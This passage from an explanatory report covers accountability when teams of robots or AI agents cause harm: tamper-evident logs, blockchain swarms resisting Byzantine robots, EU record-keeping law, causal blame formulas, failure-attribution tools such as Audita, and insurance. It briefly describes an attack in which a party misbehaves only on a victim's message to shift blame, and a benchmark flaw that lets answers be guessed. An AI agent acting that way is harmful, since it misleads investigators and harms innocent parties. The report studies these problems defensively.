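To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator discloses that entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The investigator calculates the root from these and compares it with the insurer's copy. For a log of a million entries, the investigator needs only 20 hashes besides the entry itself.

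A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is in the log, but not that the log contains everything that happened. An operator might also give the insurer one root and the regulator another, so the people who hold the roots have to compare them. If an entry has few possible values, such as "stop" or "go", anyone with its hash can hash each value and see which one matches, unless the robot adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

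None of these methods can supply a reading that a robot never took or correct one that was wrong. They are most useful against tampering after an accident, when the motive for it is strongest.

### Blockchains for robot swarms

A swarm has no central computer to keep the log, and its robots may belong to owners who do not trust one another. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have tried to solve this with blockchains. Each robot holds a copy of a shared log, which stores signed messages in hash-linked blocks, and the robots all use the same rule to decide which block comes next.

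The robots' copies of the log can differ for a while. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) simulated robots that can exchange data only when they are close together, so groups that lose touch build different versions of the log. When the groups meet again, the robots keep the longer version. Messages found only in the shorter one go back into a queue and enter the log later. Their position in the blockchain shows when the swarm agreed to add them, not necessarily when the robots sent them, so an investigator would still need the clocks and counters described above.

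Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested the idea with up to 24 real robots. The robots drove around on a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what percentage was white. The correct answer was 25, but up to nine robots always reported 0. (Computer scientists call robots that send wrong information "Byzantine", whether they are faulty or malicious.)

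To report an estimate, a robot had to spend digital tokens. A program on the blockchain compared each estimate with the swarm's average and gave tokens only to robots whose estimates were close to it, so the Byzantine robots eventually ran out. Even with nine of them, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. If 15 robots had reported 25 and nine had reported 0, a plain average would have been off by more than 9 points. In one long simulation, however, two honest robots earned much less than the others because their first few estimates had been inaccurate, so losing tokens is poor evidence that a robot was faulty.

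For accountability, the log is more useful than the tokens. All the robots share it, so an investigator could recover the whole history from one surviving robot. It also needed little storage or bandwidth because it contained only short messages. In a simulation of 120 robots over 10 hours, the log grew to 73.6 megabytes, and each robot sent data at an average of about 2 kilobytes a second. One robot with a *Boxi* unit would record about 1.5 terabytes in the same time, roughly 20,000 times the size of the log. The blockchain could hold hashes of such recordings, but the recordings would have to be stored elsewhere.

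A single survivor may also lack the latest messages. When eight robots shared an arena of 3.6 square metres, each was out of contact with the others most of the time. If one had fallen into a lake while out of contact, everything it had recorded since its last contact would have been lost.

#### Checking facts outside the log

A blockchain can protect a false report as well as a true one. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by having several robots examine the same thing. Twelve real robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the colour of a landmark, while up to four of them attacked the process by lying, refusing to vote or blocking the others' view. In 200 trials totalling more than 22 hours, the swarm rejected every false proposal that came from the attackers' reports.

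The method works as long as attackers control no more than a third of the voting tokens. A decision requires robots to commit two-thirds of the tokens available for that vote, and the majority of those tokens determines the outcome. A higher threshold would let attackers with just under a third of the tokens block every decision by not voting, while a lower one would let them cast a majority of the votes and get a false answer accepted.

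Voting works for a landmark that a dozen robots can look at in turn, but an accident is often over in a second. In the warehouse case, A and B may have been the only robots close enough to detect the pushes. If their logs contradicted each other, there would be no majority to decide between them.

#### Swarms that robots can join

The experiments with tokens assumed a fixed group of robots. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier filter can fail when new robots keep arriving. The filter accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average, so robots that always reported 9 points below the average got past it and lowered the result.

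In the new system, robots vote on which members to expel, and any robot on at least half of the lists of suspects must leave. Newcomers must contribute valid estimates before they can vote. In one simulation, pairs of Byzantine robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80 per cent but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. When newcomers needed only one, the Byzantine robots voted out the honest ones and at times made up the whole swarm. The blockchain could then stall, which would also stop the shared log. Tests with eight real robots showed a similar pattern, but with only one run per setting.

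Each robot chooses its suspects by a method that the others cannot see, to make cheating harder. The log can therefore show which robots voted against another robot but not their reasons, which the owner of an expelled delivery robot would probably want to know.

A blockchain makes most sense for robots with different owners, such as delivery robots from several companies that share a pavement. If one operator owns all the robots, it may control a majority of the keys and could rewrite the log. A warehouse operator would do better to send its hashes to an insurer or a regulator, which is simpler and does not rely on the robots.

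### What the law requires

The European Union AI Act's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor how the system works and follow it after sale. Under *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

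These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by certain safety laws.

Many robot teams may never come under these articles. AI in a machine is generally high-risk only if it serves a safety function and the machine needs an outside assessment. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The omnibus also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act's logging articles may not apply directly to machines such as warehouse robots.

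The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and is more specific. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, and a log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. A machine that can change its own behaviour by learning must also record how its safety software makes decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. However, the regulation requires these records only so that the maker can prove to a national authority that the machine complies, and an injured worker has no direct right to see them.

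Cars have separate rules under UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, which covers systems that steer a car within its lane while the driver does something else. The car must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. The data must survive a severe crash and be protected against tampering. The car is expected to store 2,500 events, which the drafters thought would cover about six months.

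| Rule | What someone must record | For how long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, all machines with safety software | Interventions and safety software versions | 5 years | January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, machines that learn | Safety decisions | 1 year | January 2027 |
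| UN Regulation No. 157 | Control changes, emergencies, collisions and failures | About 2,500 events | January 2021 |

None of these rules expressly requires a record of what robots send to one another. The UN regulation also allows a clock error of one second, in which a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres. That precision is enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but too coarse to show which of two driverless cars moved first. The regulation would not have helped in San Francisco or Wuhan either, because neither the United States nor China has joined the agreement behind it.

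Six months is also shorter than the three years an injured person in the EU generally has to bring a claim over a defective product. A sensible company would save the log of the accident itself, if only because a court may presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. But the worker may also want to know whether A and B had nearly collided several times the year before, and the operator may already have lawfully deleted the logs from that period.

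### Workers' privacy and trade secrets

A record detailed enough to explain an accident also shows how people work. The ethical black box can store pictures and sound, and a log of the supervisor's screen shows how quickly the supervisor responds to each alarm. A manager might be tempted to use these records to rank employees. In 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business for monitoring of this kind. The company's system flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one and tracked how long scanners were idle.

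EU data protection law requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Operators can reduce the conflict with accident investigation by keeping different records for different lengths of time. Map and software versions contain little personal data except about the people who edit them, so an operator can keep them for years. It could delete video after an hour unless an alarm goes off or a worker reports a near miss. It could also let the safety team, but not the managers who decide on pay, see the console log. The law can also help an injured worker, who generally has the right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, including video.

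A log may reveal a company's secrets, such as how a robot plans its route or which goods a customer is selling. Hunt and Hauert point out that warehouse robots can work without identifying what they carry, which leaves less information to steal. With a Merkle tree, a company can disclose the two minutes before an accident and prove that they come from the original log, while keeping the rest of the day private. The investigator should choose which minutes to disclose, since the company might leave out the moment when A first detected B.

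Even a fully disclosed log may be impossible to interpret, because the draft standard for the ethical black box allows for 9,999 decision codes and leaves their meaning to the manufacturer or operator. If A's log shows decision 0412 just before the push, with no reason attached, the worker's expert cannot interpret it without A's codebook. Manufacturers could deposit the codebook with a regulator when they sell the robot, before any accident is in dispute.

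## How can blame be divided among many causes?

Suppose the logs from the warehouse case are complete and undisputed. The map was wrong, nobody stopped the robots, and A and B each pushed the rack hard enough to bring it down. The operator, the integrator and the two makers could still argue about how much of the accident each of them caused. Courts settle such arguments by comparing how careless each party was, which leaves a lot to judgment. For two decades, computer scientists have been trying to find a way to calculate at least the causal part of that judgment.

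### When is something a cause?

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. In the warehouse case, the map error and the missing stop both count as causes under this test, but neither robot's push does, because either push alone was enough to cause the injury.

The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another would have. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, retells the story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy obviously broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her throw. Similarly, if A had toppled the rack half a second before B reached it, A would not count as a cause under the but-for test, even though it was the only robot that did any damage.

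The test that Porter and colleagues recommend does count both pushes as causes. Lawyers call it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Something is a cause, C, of a harm if there is a set S of things that really happened, including C, such that

S is enough for the harm, but S without C is not.

A's push was a cause because it belongs to a set of three conditions, with the map error and the missing stop, that was enough to injure the worker, and the other two alone were not. B's push also happened, but this set doesn't have to include it. The same reasoning makes B's push a cause.

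Halpern objects that the test never defines "enough". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems enough to kill her, so the test wrongly makes Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison is enough only if Pamela is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern thinks this doesn't help, because once Pamela has drunk the tea she will die whether or not that condition holds. He also asks where the list of conditions would end, since it might also have to rule out immunity or an antidote.

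### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, avoid this problem by requiring the investigator to write down a model first. The model lists everything that could have been different and has an equation for how each thing depends on the others. For the warehouse, let M = 1 if the map is wrong, N = 1 if nobody stops the robots, and A = 1 and B = 1 if those robots push the rack. The harm, H, is then

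H = M × N × max(A, B)

so H = 1 only if the map is wrong, nobody stops the robots, and at least one of them pushes. (A fuller model would make the pushes depend on the map, but the scores below would be the same.)

In plain words, C is an actual cause of H if it meets three conditions:

1. C and H both really happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables so that H goes away when C changes. With C back at its real value, H must occur again, even if some or all of the other variables also go back to their real values.
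3. No smaller part of C would meet the second condition.

If we suppose that B did not push (B = 0), the rack falls if A = 1 and stays up if A = 0, so A's push is a cause. B's push is a cause for the same reason. The second condition also explains why Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to break. His throw could make a difference only if Suzy didn't throw, but his rock never actually hit an unbroken bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference even when Suzy doesn't throw.

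Whether someone counts as a cause can depend on which actions the model treats as possible. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to do harm. If the first defendant could only release everything or nothing, the second is not a cause, because its 13 units never make a difference. But if the first could have released just 4 units, the second's 13 would have been needed to cause the harm, so it counts as a cause. Similarly, whether an investigator counts one robot as a cause could depend on whether another robot could have pushed gently or could only push or stop.

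Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model is right instead of what "cause" means. After a drunk teenager dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician may reasonably study different causes. In a lawsuit, however, each party will want the model that helps its case. The site owner in the warehouse case would prefer one with no variable for the bolts that should have anchored the rack, because a factor missing from the model cannot count as a cause.

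A later refinement ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores changes that would make the situation less normal. This keeps an investigator from blaming 99 doctors for not treating a patient who was not assigned to them. It could also help a robot maker avoid blame. In Halpern's example, a seat belt met the legal standard but broke under extreme force, and the law would blame the circumstances rather than the belt. The makers of A and B would say the same about robots that met their specifications. Halpern admits that anyone who can choose the ranking can make any causal claim false.

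### Scoring how close each cause came

On the definition so far, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act makes the difference. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

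In the warehouse case, a correct map would have prevented the accident with no other change, so the map error scores 1. The missing stop also scores 1. A's push makes the difference only after one other change, the removal of B's push, so it scores 1/2. B's push also scores 1/2.

These scores measure how close each act came to deciding the outcome. Several acts can be decisive at once, which is why the scores add up to 3. A judge could not use them as shares to divide $1 million in damages.

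The score also falls as more robots do the same thing. If ten robots had each pushed hard enough, each push would score 1/10. Halpern calls the formula naive and suggests that the score could instead halve with every extra change, or that some changes could count for more than others. He cites experiments in which people judged responsibility in roughly this way. Later experiments suggest that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation where the act is decisive.

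Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because people may not know what their actions will do. In one of Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each should expect to have.

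The same calculation applies to the technician who failed to update the map. If the technician thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that this would lead to an injury, the degree of blame is 1/1,000. If robots had been driving into the closed aisle all week and the technician should have put the chance at 1 in 20, the degree of blame on that basis is 1/20. The definition doesn't specify whether to use what people knew or what they should have known. Halpern notes that some legal theories have used the first, some the second, and some what people believe after the accident.

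### Dividing the whole

A method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 can divide blame into shares. He designed it to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly, but it also works for losses. The method considers every order in which the four causes could be added one at a time. In each order, it assigns the whole accident to the cause that completes it. Each cause's share of the blame is its average across all the orders.

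Four causes can arrive in 24 orders. The map error completes the accident in the 6 orders where it comes last. It also does so in the 4 orders where it comes third and a push comes last, because the missing stop and the other push are already there. That makes 10 orders, and the missing stop also completes the accident in 10. A's push completes it only when it comes third, after the map error and the missing stop in either order, which happens in 2 orders. B's push also completes it in 2.

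The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of causes, S is any set of causes that excludes cause i, |S| is its size, and v is 1 if a set is enough for the accident and 0 if not. For the map error, two sets of two causes contribute 1/12 each and one set of three contributes 1/4, for a total of 5/12.

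| | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map error | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| Missing stop | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| A's push | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| B's push | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

The shares depend on how the causes are grouped, which makes them less ready for use in a settlement than they look. The operator was responsible for the map and normally answers for its supervisor too. If the map error and the missing stop count as two separate causes, their combined share is 5/6. If the operator counts as a single party, there are only three parties and six orders. The operator completes the accident in four of them, so its share falls to 2/3, although nothing about the accident has changed. Adding robots would instead increase the combined share of the operator and supervisor. With ten robots all pushing hard enough, the combined share of the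 pushes drops from 1/6 to 1/66, leaving the operator and supervisor with almost all the blame.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that make a series of decisions together. It defines the total blame as the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and its actual result. Shapley's method is the only one that divides exactly this amount, treats equal contributors equally, and bases each member's blame only on their own contributions, so that their blame rises as those contributions rise. But the paper shows that this method can penalise a team member for doing better.

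Shapley's method can blame a robot more for making a better choice, as an invented example shows. Robot A can take a short route, which would allow 10 deliveries an hour if robot B gave way, or a detour, which allows one delivery an hour whatever B does. B never gives way, so the robots deliver nothing while A takes the short route. The method then blames A for 0.5 of the 10 missing deliveries and B for 9.5. If A sensibly takes the detour, the team misses only 9 deliveries, but A's blame rises to 4.5 because the team could no longer make 10 deliveries an hour even if B gave way.

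The Banzhaf index, a related method, counts combinations instead of orders, and it can assign more blame than there is harm. Suppose a heavier rack would fall only if at least two of three robots pushed it, and all three did. The index blames each robot for half the harm, so the total blame is one and a half times the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both faults but leaves some of the harm unassigned.

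They also propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the investigator lacks information about how they behaved. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The rule is fair to a worker with no access to the logs, but it would also benefit an operator that had lost its own logs. These methods also assess average performance, whereas an investigator usually has one accident to explain. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later adapts the idea of actual causes to specific events in a run of decisions.

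### Why a cause is not a breach

The injured worker's presence in the aisle was also a cause of the accident, and it scores 1 because nobody would have been hurt without it. Adding it to the list of causes gives it a Shapley share of 3/10, the same as the map error's and six times that of either push. But nobody would cut the worker's compensation by 30 per cent for standing in an aisle that was supposed to be closed to robots.

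The blocked fire exit gives an equally odd result. The exit would clear if either robot went first, so each maker's rule of giving way scores 1, even when neither maker is responsible on Braham and van Hees's account. The arithmetic is correct in both examples, but it measures only what made a difference and leaves out who was supposed to do what.

In 2018 Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure of blameworthiness that comes closer to judging conduct. It compares what a person did with what they could have done instead:

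blameworthiness = (p − q) × (N − c) ÷ N

Here p is the probability of harm given what the person did, q is the probability under the alternative, c is the extra cost of the alternative, and N sets how much weight cost gets. The probabilities come from the person's own beliefs, and blameworthiness is the highest result across the alternatives. Suppose the integrator skips a $20,000 test that would have removed a 1 per cent risk of an accident. If N is $100,000, its blameworthiness is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. If N is $25,000, the result is 0.002, because cost reduces blame more when N is smaller. Someone has to choose N, and that choice is a moral judgment about how much people should spend on safety.

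This measure has the same problem as the but-for test when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If the maker of A is certain that B will push the rack anyway, then p and q are equal and A's maker has no blameworthiness. The same is true of B's maker if they are certain that A will push it. In 2019 Meir Friedenberg and Halpern therefore proposed judging the group first and then dividing its blameworthiness among the members by Shapley's method. Together the two makers could have kept the rack standing, so each would get half of the group's blameworthiness.

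Perhaps no formula for dividing blame can satisfy everyone. Hiller and colleagues listed properties that seem desirable in a measure of each member's contribution to a risk. They found that the properties setting a minimum for a contribution conflict with those setting a maximum, so they offer two measures, one for each set.

### Can software find the culprit?

A real log may contain thousands of entries, and somebody has to find the causes before scoring them. Researchers have mostly tested software for finding causes on teams of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks. Their mistakes are easier to study than robots' mistakes because nearly everything the agents do is text.

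The best-known test, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 records of agent teams that failed at a task, in which people have marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. According to Du and Chen, the best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Always choosing the first step would have been right almost as often. Figures in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imply that this rule finds the error in about 12 per cent of cases (21 of 182).

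Scores have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 52.7 per cent for identifying the step. Its program first identifies which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and determines which correction would have made the task succeed. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. The program correctly identified step 16 as the one at fault.

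Some of the improvement comes from better language models. With the model behind those top scores, one of the original methods already finds the right step in 31.5 per cent of cases. Jin and colleagues instead train a small program to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activity, and it finds the right step in about 42 per cent of cases.

Both programs do much better on Who&When Pro, a newer test made by inserting errors into records. Deng and colleagues' program finds the faulty step in 80.3 per cent of 300 cases, and Jin and colleagues' program finds it in 91.4 per cent of a larger set after training on other cases from the same test. But inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the test the agent stops writing out its reasoning after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per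 cent of the time. The original test has human labels, but *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes it as small, with little variety in its agents and tasks.

Even with a perfect score, such a program would not be a good judge of the warehouse case. The tests define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This combines the but-for test with a rule that selects the first cause. Under this definition, the program would pick the map error and ignore the supervisor, whose failure came later, and it could never pick either push. Du and Chen point to a similar omission in Who&When. In 58.7 per cent of its records, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others said nothing when the error occurred and was not labelled as responsible.

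### Audita

Du and Chen designed their system, Audita, for fleets of machines, to address shared causes, missing actions and duties together. It works from signed and sealed records of the commands that machines, programs and people send one another.

Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident, such as an order to a robot that was already locked. It then uses a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition to find the smallest set of causes whose removal would have prevented the harm. For the rack, that set can be the map error alone, the missing stop alone, or both pushes together. Each cause scores 1 divided by the size of its set, so the map error and the missing stop each score 1 and each push scores 1/2, as before. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events without it to check that the harm goes away or becomes less likely.

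Each party gets the highest score of any cause it belongs to. A company therefore cannot change its score by splitting one command into three, which it might be able to do with Shapley's method.

Finally, Audita compares what each party did with a list of duties registered in advance. It finds a party culpable only if that party breached a duty and was a cause of the accident. The makers of A and B would be involved but not culpable if their robots broke no registered rule. The operator would be culpable for the map if it had registered a duty to keep the map current. A supervisor who broke a rule without affecting the outcome would be found in breach but cleared of causing the accident, a result that a program built to name one culprit cannot give.

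#### How well it did

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three agents solved the problem, another combined their answers, and the last one checked the result. Audita's scores differed from the correct ones by 0.159 on average, compared with 0.223 for Shapley's method and 0.589 for a language-model judge. When the agents used the smallest of three models, Shapley's method was more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111.

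The comparison favours Audita, because the correct scores come from the same definition of responsibility that it uses. Under that definition, two agents were jointly responsible in at least 95 per cent of the failures, usually because the agent that combined the answers should have caught a mistake. The judge could name only one agent, so it was bound to do badly. It was also a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-72B, and a current model that could name several agents would probably do better.

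The other test, CulpaBench, consists of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility shared by robots and people. Audita got every score right, including when either of two commands would have caused the accident alone and each should get half the blame. Methods that remove one command at a time gave both commands zero. Audita assigned no blame in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

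The judges also struggled when the party at fault had failed to act. In 74 incidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt first. Audita assigned blame only to the party that should have given the order. When the list of suspects left that party out, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs.

A perfect score on CulpaBench is limited evidence because Audita checks its results by removing commands and rerunning the simulation, the same method that produced the correct answers, while the judges had only a transcript. Du and Chen wrote separate code for the answers, so the test is good evidence that Audita applies its definition correctly. It cannot establish that the definition suits real accidents or that a real warehouse would provide the evidence Audita needs.

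The simulation is also simple. It runs in steps of a tenth of a second and defines a safety incident as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Du and Chen based most types of incident on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those records involved two causes that were each sufficient. They took that type from the legal and philosophical literature. The double push in the warehouse case may therefore be rarer in practice than its place in the theory suggests.

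#### Who writes the duties

When Du and Chen kept the facts of the simulated incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8 per cent of the findings on culpability flipped. Some change is expected, since a supervisor with no duty to stop the robots cannot breach one. But the effect is so large that whoever writes the list of duties influences the verdict more than the calculation does. Du and Chen conclude that anyone giving a verdict should state the standard they used.

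Audita provably never finds a party culpable if that party followed its registered duties. This protects a careful supervisor, but it would also protect an integrator that had registered no duty to test A and B together, even though a court could find that integrator careless. The record might not show that the test was missing, because the test would have taken place months before the robots exchanged any commands.

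Du and Chen also prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and blame everyone whose mistake caused harm. The two aims conflict over honest mistakes, such as when an agent follows every rule, reasons consistently and still gets the wrong answer. Audita clears that agent, whereas strict liability would still require someone to pay for the harm.

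### Would Audita's assumptions hold in a real warehouse?

Audita's guarantees depend on replaying events exactly, which is possible for software if someone has kept the same models, settings and random numbers and runs one replay at a time. If a company rents its language model from a supplier, Audita can only repeat the events many times and estimate how much a cause raised the risk. Replaying a falling rack is harder still, because a simulation would need the weight on each shelf, the friction of the floor and the force of each push. The claim that either push alone was enough would depend on those estimates, and if B's push fell slightly short, A's score would rise to 1.

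Replays also take time. Audita's search took about a second for 8 interacting causes and a minute for 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added cause. At that rate, 20 causes would take over an hour and 60 would take more than 100 million years. An investigator would have to narrow down the list first, and could leave out a cause by doing so.

Another assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. But the operator may hold its robots' keys, and a dishonest insider can cause trouble with a valid key. In one attack that Du and Chen tried, one party misbehaved only when it received an ordinary message from a chosen victim, so the victim's harmless message became an actual cause of the accident. In all 600 incidents with attacks of this kind, the victim's causal score rose to 1, so dividing blame by Shapley or Chockler–Halpern scores alone would have helped the attacker. Audita identified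 the attacker every time and never found the victim culpable, because the victim had breached no duty.

If someone deletes part of the record, Audita reports a range instead of a single score. Without the evidence of B's push, for example, A's score would be between 1/2 and 1. Audita also reports whose evidence is missing, which gives people less incentive to lose a log than the Blackstone rule alone would.

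The assumption that all influence passes through recorded messages fits robot teams worst, since robots such as A and B also react to what their sensors detect. Du and Chen tested this weakness by moving 31 per cent of the coordination between machines out of the record. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned anyone too much in 1,200 trials. In a swarm, far more than 31 per cent of the influence could be missing from the record, and Audita might then clear a robot because nothing in the record connected it to the accident.

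Engineers could reduce this gap by making each robot log each detection as if it were a received message. An entry recording that B detected A at 1.2 metres and turned left would give Audita a link to follow, though an investigator would still need to check the entry against other evidence, such as video from a ceiling camera.

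## Could victims be compensated without finding out who was at fault?

Even with good records, it can take years to work out who was responsible for an accident, and the injured person needs money long before that. The worker in the warehouse case may be covered by workers' compensation, which pays medical bills and part of lost wages without proof of fault, but usually nothing for pain and suffering. In most countries, no such scheme covers a visitor hit by the same rack or a child hit by a drone. Reformers have suggested making one party pay regardless of fault, requiring insurance, setting up a fund, or making the robots themselves legally liable.

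### Making one party pay

The operator is usually the easiest party for a victim to find. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. They would pay for harm without proof of fault, up to €2 million for a death or injury, and would be required to carry insurance. The European Commission left strict liability out of its own proposal two years later. Strict liability would give the operator in the warehouse case a strong reason to correct the map, slow the robots down and keep people out of the aisles. But the operator could not rewrite the robots' software, and it could hardly have judged which model was safer when it bought them.

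Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose that the maker pay for an accident when neither the operator nor the victim was careless. A careless operator would pay for the harm it caused, and a victim who alone was careless would bear the loss. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability?*, stresses that the maker would pay in such no-fault cases even if the robot had no defect and did not malfunction, so the rule goes further than product liability.

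The reasoning is that a court can find out whether an operator updated a map, so the threat of a negligence claim is enough to make operators do it. But a court can hardly decide whether a maker should have spent another million dollars on research. The maker will weigh that question properly only if it has to pay for the accidents that still happen when everyone else is careful.

In the model that Guerra and colleagues use, expected harm falls in inverse proportion to what the maker spends on safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker sells 1,000 robots to careful operators, and that doubling its spending halves the harm:

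| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $16 million | $17 million |
| $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |

If victims bear these losses, the maker pays only the first column and has little reason to spend more than $1 million. If it must compensate them, it pays the total and will choose to spend $4 million. At $4 million, the last dollar spent on safety prevents one dollar of harm, and spending another $4 million would prevent only $2 million more.

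Safety and compensation together cost $8,000 per robot at the best level of safety spending and $17,000 at the lowest. A maker that spent too little on safety would also have to charge more than its competitors, so customers would tend to buy the safer robot even if they knew nothing about safety.

However, careful operators would pay nothing for accidents under this rule, so they might run their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect makers to respond by charging for use. If each hour of work causes $2 of expected harm, the maker can charge an extra $2 an hour, and the operator will run the robot only when the work is worth the higher price.

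No country has tried the rule, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge, and their model has only one maker, which is a serious limitation for robot teams. Suppose the maker of robot A could prevent $1.5 million of harm in encounters with robot B by spending $1 million. If the two makers split all compensation equally, A's maker would save only $750,000, so it would not make the change. B's maker would have the same reason not to make a similar change.

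The legal economist Steven Shavell has proposed that makers of automated vehicles pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Each maker could then owe the full loss, which would restore its reason to spend the $1 million. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have no reason to sue if they received nothing. A legislature could instead make the integrator pay for harm from robots' interactions, since it can test A and B together. But many integrators are small firms that could not pay a $3 million claim without insurance.

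### Compulsory insurance

Robotaxi companies already have to carry liability insurance in much of the United States. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) lists 38 states with rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Waymo will get fleet and product liability insurance from Allianz Partners for its launches in London and Munich.

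Insurers also began to sell more policies for other robots in 2026. In October the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine announced one that pays for repairs, for injuries and damage to others, and for replacement workers or rented robots. It costs about 20 per cent more than conventional industrial cover, according to PYMNTS. It is meant to make it easier for companies to adopt robots (이, 2026, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*). In Britain, a sister company and a broker launched what they call the country's first household policy for humanoid robots (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*). It covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions (Beinsure, 2026, *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance*).

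In China, the insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month, which suits companies that rent them out for a single show. A business incubator in Hubei paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) to insure each of two humanoids in November 2025, according to *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). The maximum payout was 500,000 yuan a year, so the premium was about 1 per cent of the maximum if that limit applied to each robot, or about 2 per cent if it covered both together.

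#### How insurers set prices

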